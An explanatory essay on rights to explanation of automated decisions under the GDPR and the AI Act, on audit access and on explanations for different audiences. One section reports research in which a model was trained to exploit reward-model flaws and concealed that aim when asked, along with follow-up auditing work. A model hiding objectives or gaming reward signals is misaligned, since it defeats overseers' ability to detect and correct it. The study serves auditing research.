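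A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so on the ground that the agency had met its obligations, although the agency had told CK nothing more. When CK sued again, the Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's account was contrary to the facts, because the information given to CK showed that her credit standing was very good, while the profiling had found the opposite.

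The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data the mechanism used. It must do so even when the mechanism is complex, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. For profiling like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

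Two parts of this ruling closely match distinctions that researchers make. A complete technical account is not enough, but a counterfactual can be, as Miller's work on contrastive explanation would suggest. The words "actually applied" also appear to require faithfulness. The council could not meet that standard with the invented reason about the gap between March and April, however convincing it looked.

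The ruling is harder to apply to a language model than to a credit score. A scoring formula has a short list of inputs, such as age and address. The council's model reads all 32 words of the applicant's statement, so a list of the data it used would just repeat her statement. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment from the Court of Justice of the European Union, adds that people should understand *how* the organisation used their data. In the sister's case, only a counterfactual or something similar would tell her how.

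The Court did not adopt everything the Vienna court's expert had asked for. He wanted the agency to give CK the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the explanation. Under the judgment, an organisation that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets override access. The authority may have to do much of the checking of whether an explanation is true.

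It is unclear whether any of this covers the council, because a caseworker makes the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the same court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. If the council's caseworkers follow nearly every recommendation to refuse, an applicant could argue that the recommendation is the real decision. That argument might fail, because the SCHUFA case involved two separate organisations. But it would make how often caseworkers follow the recommendations legally important, and an auditor could measure that without any explanation of the model.

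### The AI Act and the postponed deadlines

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits (Annex III). Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy, known limitations and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Somebody has to test the system to produce the accuracy and performance results. Article 13 mainly requires documentation, which would go to the council using the system rather than to the applicant.

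Under *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the deployer owes the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a system listed in Annex III, except those in its second point, so it can still apply when a caseworker is involved. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In a commentary written shortly before the Act's adoption, AlgoSoc questioned what Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but concluded that it could still be useful. It probably adds most in cases like the sister's, where a person decides with a model's help.

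The wording of Article 86 could allow a minimal explanation. The council might write, "A language model recommended refusal. A caseworker reviewed your file and agreed, because we found no rent liability." This covers the system's role and the main element of the decision, but doesn't tell the applicant that her choice of words mattered. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Court of Justice read that purpose into the GDPR and might do the same for Article 86.

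The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, which include Article 13. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Commission's updated text shows no amendment to it. It therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the date when the Act became generally applicable according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

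Two other provisions make the effect of Article 86 less certain. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. But Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and the legislators listed exactly what they wanted to postpone. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of systems already in service when the high-risk rules begin, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A council with an old model might therefore claim that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until 2030, so an applicant it refuses now may not be able to rely on that article alone.

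Illinois SB 315 takes a different approach, with annual independent audits from 2028.

| Provision | What it calls for | From when |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | An explanation to the person | Already applies |
| GDPR Article 22 | Limits on automated decisions, and human review | Already applies |
| AI Act Article 13 | Documentation for the deployer, and a design that lets the deployer interpret outputs | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
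| AI Act Article 86 | An explanation to the affected person | 2 August 2026 on the face of the text, with uncertain effect until later |
| Illinois SB 315 | A test, in the form of an annual independent audit | 2028 |

None of the four European provisions requires anyone to run the auditor's test on 400 pairs of files. The Omnibus does make some tests easier, because its new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. Without such data, the council could not compare refusal rates between ethnic groups. But the article expressly creates no obligation for deployers to look for bias.

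### When the explainer has something to defend

Both rights to an explanation depend on an account from the organisation whose decision is in question. Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this defeats the purpose. Their reasoning has roughly these steps:

1. A person who asks for an explanation often wants to challenge the decision, while the organisation that provides it wants the decision to stand.
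2. The organisation chooses the explanation method, its settings and the data it uses for comparison. It may also have chosen the model.
3. A complex model's output has no single correct post-hoc explanation. Reasonable methods disagree, and no accepted standard determines which is right.
4. The organisation can therefore select an explanation that serves its interests without stating anything false.
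5. The person sees one decision and one explanation, and has no means of detecting the selection.
6. An examiner with enough access to check the explanation could test the model directly, and would not need the explanation.

They conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve what the law wants from them when the parties' interests conflict.

There is good evidence that attribution methods disagree. In the earlier example with two words, the score for "sister" ranged from −0.05 to 0.70 depending on the method. A council that wanted to show that family ties played no part could publish the −0.05 score and describe its method honestly. Someone who controls a model can also make attribution methods give misleading scores, so requiring one method by law would not solve the problem.

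Counterfactuals are more reliable, because anyone with access to the model can check them. But the council would still choose which to send. It could truthfully tell the applicant either that she would have received an award if she had rented from a stranger, or that she would have received one if she had written "renting" instead of "staying with". The second explanation exposes a fault that the first makes sound like a policy. The Court of Justice's remark about varying the data doesn't settle who chooses the variation.

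The premise that interests conflict holds for an appeal, but not for every request for an explanation. A council that wants to stop wrongly refusing applications shares the applicant's interest in a true explanation, at least if she is not threatening to sue. Bordt and colleagues limit their conclusion to adversarial settings, so it is not an argument against a developer using LIME to find bugs.

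The last step of their argument seems too quick, because an auditor with full access still has to decide what to test. She would think to compare relatives with strangers only if she already suspected a problem with relatives. An explanation can give her that suspicion, though it is safer if she generates the explanation herself.

### Giving auditors access

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need to do more than send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal activations, so auditors can search for failures systematically, study components separately and fine-tune the model to see what it is capable of. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

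For the council, this last kind could be the most valuable. If a memo had told the temporary staff how to label payments to relatives, the auditor would find it among the labelling instructions rather than in the weights, and it would explain the pattern of refusals better than any diagram of the network.

Giving auditors independent access addresses much of Bordt and colleagues' argument, because the organisation no longer chooses the method or the result. It does little for the applicant unless the auditor's findings reach her, since she still receives the council's own account. Suppliers will also object that access puts their trade secrets at risk. Casper and colleagues reply that secure facilities, restricted interfaces and confidentiality agreements can reduce that risk. The Court of Justice relied on a similar idea when it ruled that disputed trade secrets should go to an authority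 or court.

Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain information and documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for it where necessary. An equality body could use this to read the supplier's test results. The article covers information and documents that the Act requires someone to create or keep, so it does not clearly entitle the body to run the model. These bodies keep any powers they have under other laws.

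### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin proposed using models that need no post-hoc explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in places, because one that matched the model on every input could replace it. When a short list of rules makes the decision, the rules are the explanation, so an organisation cannot choose whichever explanation method suits it.

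Rudin disputed the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, and criticised the notional graph from DARPA's programme that depicted such a trade-off. In her best-known example, from criminal justice, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts.

That evidence comes from tables whose columns have clear meanings. Letters from benefit applicants lack this structure, and a word-counting model would probably misread many of them. The council could still use part of Rudin's idea. A language model could fill in a form (pays rent: yes or no; landlord; written agreement: yes or no), and fixed rules could turn it into a recommendation. The model might wrongly enter "pays rent: no" for the sister's case, and nobody could fully explain why. But the caseworker, the applicant and the auditor could all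 see the entry and compare it with the letter.

### Looking for a hidden objective

A table of refusal rates or a list of rules would not help an auditor who wants to know what a general model has learned to pursue. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find this out. They gave a model an objective and asked teams who did not know what it was to find it.

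The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's outputs during training. The researchers trained the model on invented documents that described these supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit only some of the flaws. The model also exploited the rest, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just the specific behaviours it was trained on. It did not reveal the aim when asked.

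Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access to the weights and the training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it.

Casper and colleagues would predict this, but the comparison includes only one unsuccessful team. Teams had access to both the weights and the data or to neither, so the result doesn't show which mattered. The data may also have made the task unusually easy, because they contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited. A supplier whose model developed an unwanted aim by accident would have no such documents.

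Later work has automated the search. Anthropic reported in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) that a single AI agent identified the planted objective in 13% of attempts, and that combining findings from many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Its investigating agent did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts, while tools that examined the model's internals helped in some cases. Models that learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples, which supports the suspicion that the 2025 experiment was a favourable case.

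The *AuditBench* result somewhat weakens the case for white-box access, but it measures how well an AI agent uses the tools, and a skilled person might get more from them. It also shows that auditors can learn about a model's hidden tendencies from behaviour alone if they try enough different prompts. These tests reveal how the model tends to behave, but auditors need further evidence to establish the aim behind that behaviour.

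Reasoning traces might supply some of that evidence. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that reasoning models could seldom control the form or content of their traces when instructed to. It took this as a sign that traces were still useful for monitoring, but said developers would need to keep checking as models improved. Auditors would have to ask for the original traces, because commercial services often show customers only a summary.

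## Whom explanations serve when interests conflict

By now the council could explain the sister's case accurately to each of the four people who asked about it. The developer has traced the refusal to the phrase "staying with my sister". The auditor has found that the model refuses people who rent from relatives more often than people who rent from strangers. The four explanations might read like this:

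| Person | An explanation that would serve them |
|---|---|
| Applicant | "We refused your claim because we found that you owe no rent. A computer system recommended this and a caseworker agreed. The system would have recommended an award if you had written 'renting a room from my sister'. Our rules treat the two alike if you have a written agreement. Send us the one you signed in April, and a different caseworker will decide again." |
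| Caseworker | "Recommendation: refuse. Often wrong when the landlord is a relative. The statement mentions an agreement signed in April. Check it first." |
| Auditor | "In 400 pairs of files, the model refused only the version with a relative 92 times, and only the version with a stranger 12 times. The files, the model version and the labelling instructions are attached." |
| Developer | "Changing 'staying with' to 'renting a room from' turns the refusal into an award. So does switching off the 'family' components. Suspected cause: labels that count rent paid to relatives as household contributions." |

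All four explanations are true, but the council, as the deployer, would rather send some than others. The developer's note stays inside the organisation, and the caseworker's warning prevents mistakes. In the letter to the applicant, however, the council admits a fault, which makes a challenge more likely.

### Where the explanations conflict

Detail that one person needs can slow another down. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) describes a study in which 32 people assessed AI systems using either a summary or a detailed account of the training data. The detailed version raised trust, perceived fairness and perceived understanding, and people preferred it, but it took more mental effort. The effort was moderate (3.5 on a seven-point scale), so an applicant with one letter to read might gladly make it, but a caseworker could not do so for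 every file. It is uncertain whether people actually understood more. Anik and Bunt scored participants' criticisms of the systems for accuracy, but found this hard to do reliably because people drew different, defensible conclusions from the same information.

Disclosure can conflict with the need to stop people gaming the system. The applicant's letter reveals a phrase that leads to an award, and anyone could copy it, including people who pay no rent. How much this matters depends on what the council reveals. A written agreement is a real condition in the rules, so somebody who learns about it and signs one has met the condition (forgery aside). The phrase is only a poor stand-in that the model learned, so the risk of copying is a reason to repair the model rather than keep the phrase secret. Secrecy is easier to defend for fraud checks. If the council announced that it inspects every claim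 above £100 a week, some people would claim £99. An auditor should see that threshold, but the council has a fair reason not to print it in letters. Trade secrets raise a similar problem. The Court of Justice's solution is to send disputed material to an authority or court, so the applicant again has to rely on somebody else's check.

Reassuring people conflicts with giving them a way to challenge a decision. "We considered everything you told us and applied our rules carefully" may calm the applicant, but it gives her nothing to dispute. Reassurance can appeal to caseworkers too. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”*, an essay about risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, describes "liability shielding" among the people who use them and calls for better ways to contest decisions. A council caseworker who follows a wrong recommendation can point to the reason on her screen, but if she overrules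 a correct one, she can cite only her own judgement. The firewall analysts in Ehsan's consulting job, by contrast, risked blame by following the system. The effect of an explanation therefore depends partly on whom the organisation blames.

### Can one account serve everybody?

The four texts illustrate a common argument in human-centred research:

1. People in different positions ask different questions about the same output.
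2. Information that answers one question well leaves out or buries what somebody else needs.
3. So no single explanation serves everyone.

People's questions differ, but some are shared across roles. The applicant and the caseworker both want to know whether anyone looked at the agreement. The claim about missing information is clearest for the auditor, who needs refusal rates for 400 pairs of files, which no explanation of a single refusal contains.

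One objection is that the argument rules out a single text but still allows a single source. The council could keep one faithful account of how its model behaves and show people different layers of it, with the caseworker's warning at the top, the changed phrase underneath, and the test results and component findings below that. All four texts in the table could come from this account. It would also be harder for the council to tell the applicant one thing and the auditor another, because the auditor could compare the applicant's letter with the account.

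However, the record contains only what somebody has investigated. It had no comparison of relatives with strangers until the auditor thought to make one. If an applicant asks whether the model treats foreign names differently, the council needs to run a new test, because a deeper layer won't contain the answer.

Layering explanations may not do much to reduce overload either. Anik and Bunt also tried progressive disclosure, which hides details until the reader asks for them. It did not reliably reduce mental effort, though people felt they had learned more. The study offers little evidence on whether layers can serve several audiences, because everyone in it had the same task.

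A true top layer can also mislead people who read no further. An applicant who reads "we found that you owe no rent" might conclude that her agreement is invalid. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes pairing explanations so that one clears up likely misreadings of the other without repeating it. To do this well, the council would have to find out what applicants actually misread. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) argues that when a chatbot explains something, its timing, tone, persona and the conversation history shape how people interpret the explanation. If that is right, two people could receive the same fact from the same record and come away with different explanations. The paper presents this as an opening vision for research, not as a finding.

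The objection still holds for content, because one account can supply all four explanations, provided that people keep adding to it. But the objection leaves open who decides what goes in the top layer and who may open the others, both of which the council decides in this case.

### Does the deployer choose persuasion?

That power is the basis of a more suspicious argument:

1. The deployer chooses the explanation that people see.
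2. The deployer gains when people accept the system's output.
3. Some explanations make people accept an output whether or not it is right.
4. Organisations tend to choose what benefits them.
5. So deployers tend to choose explanations that persuade.

An organisation that deploys an AI system can mostly choose which explanations to give, although suppliers build some into their software and the law sets limits. Many of the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied gave explanations mainly to their own engineers, so a deployer may also choose to give the public none.

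The benefit to the deployer varies more. An online shop earns money when a customer accepts its recommendation. The council saves staff time when a refusal goes unchallenged, but it also pays for appeals it loses and doesn't want caseworkers to accept awards that break its rules.

The experiments with one-sided arguments gave good evidence that explanations can persuade people of wrong answers. This can happen even when nobody intends it. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, describe a study in which people with and without a background in AI watched videos of three robots fetching food across a field of lava and rolling boulders. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One displayed only unlabelled numbers, its estimates of how good each available action was. The numbers could not show why one action was better, and viewers didn't know which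 number belonged to which action, yet both groups placed unwarranted faith in them. People with an AI background rated this robot as more intelligent although they found it the least understandable, and some expected to be able to use the numbers later. People without that background saw the robot as intelligent because they couldn't understand the numbers.

Ehsan and Riedl call such effects explainability pitfalls, meaning harmful effects of explanations that nobody intended or anticipated. They contrast these pitfalls with dark patterns, which are designs that deliberately trick users. MIRAGE, a full-day workshop at the IUI conference on 23 March 2026, took up the distinction. Its call for papers, *Misleading Impacts Resulting from AI Generated Explanations*, gives placebo explanations as an example of a dark pattern, where a company adds an explanation with no real content to increase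 trust. The council's sentence about applying its rules carefully would be a placebo explanation if somebody had written it to increase trust.

The argument doesn't depend much on intent, because an organisation that measures the wrong thing can end up persuading people without meaning to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the council tests two letters, sending each to 1,000 refused applicants, and that 100 people in each group should have received an award.

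| | Reassuring letter | Letter that names the missing document |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 30 | 90 |
| Appeals from wrongly refused people | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 90 | 40 |

The last row assumes that every justified appeal succeeds. A manager who wants fewer appeals would keep the reassuring letter and sincerely believe that it explains decisions better. The deception would be unintended but not quite accidental, since the manager wanted fewer appeals. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) allows for such cases by tracing deceptive explanations to organisational priorities as well as to malice, technical limitations and readers' biases.

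Persuading people to accept an output does no harm when the output is right, and it can help an applicant by stopping a caseworker from wrongly overruling a correct award. But a deployer can rely on this defence only after measuring separately how often people accept right and wrong outputs.

Mistakes that come to light eventually lose the deployer money and damage its reputation, so in those cases its long-term interests match everyone else's. But the council would never hear about the 90 wrong refusals, because those applicants didn't appeal.

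Misleading explanations may mostly result from poor design, which training and better methods could improve. Ehsan and Riedl recommend designs that make users stop and think, such as what-if questions, along with courses that teach designers and users to recognise pitfalls. Anik and Bunt propose warning labels stating what an explanation does not establish. These remedies help deployers who want to avoid misleading people but do little about those who benefit from it. Ehsan concedes in The Gradient that no amount of reflective design can help if the creators' incentives are misaligned.

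The best reply to this argument is that its evidence identifies a serious risk but doesn't show how common the problem is. Ehsan and Riedl's case comes from a controlled study of imaginary robots. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) warns that providers could combine explanations with data about users' biases to encourage unwarranted trust, but it doesn't establish how often they do so. The risk is greatest where the deployer counts acceptance as success and nobody outside sees the errors.

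### An experiment with 194 developers

Developers can also write poor explanations when they have nothing to gain from persuading anyone. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked 194 graduate students to explain a hypothetical device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The students had attended lectures and a lab session on explainability, mostly about technical methods, and most had experience in data science or software engineering. Nurses or volunteers would use the device, which grades the disease from 0 to 4 using a picture of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Each student spent about eight hours writing a general explanation of the system and an explanation of a single diagnosis.

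The students had to follow a written policy. In the first experiment, 124 of them each received one of six versions. The policy was either one sentence calling for clear, plain-language documentation or that sentence plus a detailed list of requirements. Its stated purpose was to preserve people's dignity or to enable people and AI to work together, or it gave no purpose. Students assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grades. In the second experiment, the other 70 received the detailed list, were told to write for nurses and patients, and lost marks if they didn't comply.

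The wording of the policy made little difference. Students often ignored requirements, and many claimed to have met ones they plainly hadn't. Grading increased compliance with most requirements, but even then only 20% reported which personal data the system used, and 47.1% explained how to report misuse or harm.

Quality stayed low in both experiments. Nahar and colleagues judged that about 88% of the solutions would make no sense to people without machine-learning expertise. Nearly all the explanations of single diagnoses highlighted parts of the eye image, but almost half of these gave no meaning for the highlighted areas. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. About two thirds of the solutions left out the wider context, such as what a patient should do next. Of four common faults, only this one became significantly rarer with grading, mainly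 in the general explanations.

A few students gave much better explanations. One told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described how it could affect their eyesight, and advised them to see a specialist urgently. The clinical professionals the researchers consulted preferred explanations that were shorter than even these and had no instructions for reading a highlighted image.

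The researchers had interviewed regulators, clinicians and patients beforehand, but they judged the explanations themselves and did not test them on nurses or patients. The students could not consult nurses or patients either. Only four explanations of a single diagnosis met the required eighth-grade reading level, but that test is harsh because the formula counts syllables and "retinopathy" has five. The second experiment specified the readers as well as grading compliance, so its improvements may not all come from enforcement. Still, the experiment is good evidence that requiring clear explanations won't produce them if the writers don't know how to write clearly. It also weakens the suspicion that a bad explanation must reflect somebody's interests.

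### Would something else serve people better?

End users may not want technical explanations. Nahar and colleagues report that people tend to care more about knowing that a model is in use, what data it uses, and whether a third party has audited it. This finding comes from their review of earlier work, including co-design studies and their own research, not from the experiment. People said they assumed they would not understand the technical details. They might value a plain account of what changed the decision if they had ever seen one.

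The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued more generally, in a 2020 paper that Pedeferri summarised in *Against Interpretability* (2021), that other means often serve the aims behind explanation better. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar doubts that people can expect an explanation for every prediction of a very large model, or that explanations will remain objective or apolitical. He adds that a model can be useful even when both the model and the explanation are wrong.

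The council's case lets us test Krishnan's claim one aim at a time. The auditor could better judge whether the model discriminates by using pairs of files than by relying on anyone's account of the model's reasons. To correct a wrong refusal, the applicant needs a new decision from someone who reads the agreement, which doesn't require her to know why the model failed. The caseworker might benefit more from the model's error rate on claims involving relatives than from an explanation of each recommendation.

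The claim is least convincing for the developer, who has to find the cause of a problem to fix it. It also depends on the alternatives being available. If an appeal takes six months, the sentence about the missing document helps the applicant a lot. An audit saves her some work but requires her to trust the auditor, and a deployer can use the label "independently audited" to reassure people, just as it can use an explanation. Even so, anyone who proposes an explanation ought to say what it is for and compare it with the best alternative way to achieve that.

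### Agents as the hard case

Suppose the council replaces its classifier with an agent. One sub-agent reads the statement, another looks up the rules and a third drafts the letter, then the agent sends the letter and closes the file. The refusal reaches the applicant before anybody has asked for an explanation. A mistake at the start also affects every later step. If the agent takes ten steps and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 82% ($0.98^{10}$).

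Three papers describe what different groups want to know about such systems. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, consider users. Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *XAgen*, interviewed and tested people who build agents. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, studied governance staff, who set and enforce an organisation's rules for using AI.

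| | Users | Developers | Governance staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | What the agent will do, and how far to trust the result | Which agent or step caused a failure | Which agents exist, what they can reach and who answers for them |
| What would help | A plan before the agent starts, warnings about weak steps, an account of how sub-agents reached a result | A flowchart of the run, places to stop and inspect it, checks on each output | An inventory, a card describing each agent, a map of connections, a record of permissions, a way to stop an agent |
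| Evidence | Jang and Sundar's argument, without user data | Wang and colleagues' 12 interviews and a test with 8 people | Elsayed and Jones's 10 interviews and a survey of 370 executives |

Jang and Sundar argue that users need fewer routine exchanges with an agent but more explanation, particularly before it acts. They criticise ChatGPT's agent mode for showing more steps than anyone can review, and for letting users pause it or take over the browser but not correct it as it works. They also warn that people may trust a result because several sub-agents agree on it. If the council's sub-agents all run on the same language model, they may misread "staying with my sister" in the same way, so their agreement may mean little.

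Developers have more practical needs. Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 people at one multinational company, including seven developers and two experts in other fields with limited knowledge of AI. One interviewee waited up to ten minutes for a whole run to finish to check a fix. XAgen, the tool they built in response, turns logs into a flowchart, collects people's feedback, and has a language model judge whether each output meets its stated goal. Eight people from the same company used it to improve a web-page workflow and an academic-writing workflow, and rated it above raw logs with a commercial monitoring tool. They liked the flowchart best. But Wang and colleagues measured only opinions, not how many faults people found or how quickly. Some participants copied the judge's reasons into their instructions to the agents, and one said its feedback was sometimes more thorough than their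 own. At the council, a judge with the goal "a polite letter that matches the recommendation" would pass the refusal letter even though the refusal was wrong.

Governance staff care less about how a model reasons than about what it can do. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees worried that agents inherit their creators' permissions. For example, someone with access to patient records can build an agent and share it with a colleague, who can then reach the records through it. In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic blocks on rule-breaking agents as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance tools, and they say its experts informed the findings. Their recommendation that governance platforms should generate agent cards automatically may be sound, but it needs independent support because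 it serves the company's commercial interests.

These needs conflict because a complete record suits governance staff but overwhelms a user, and it may contain other applicants' data. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees also want "decision traces", which include the model's chain of thought, because they "show the reasoning steps the agent took". The evidence on faithfulness gives reasons to doubt that they do. A log of tool calls is more dependable because ordinary software records what the agent did, such as which file it opened and when it sent the letter, though the log does not show why the agent took those actions.

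None of the three papers covers what the person affected by the agent needs. The applicant did not choose the agent and can't see its plan or pause it. Requiring a caseworker to approve the letter before it goes out would probably help her more than any explanation sent afterwards, especially if the caseworker has to open the signed agreement first.
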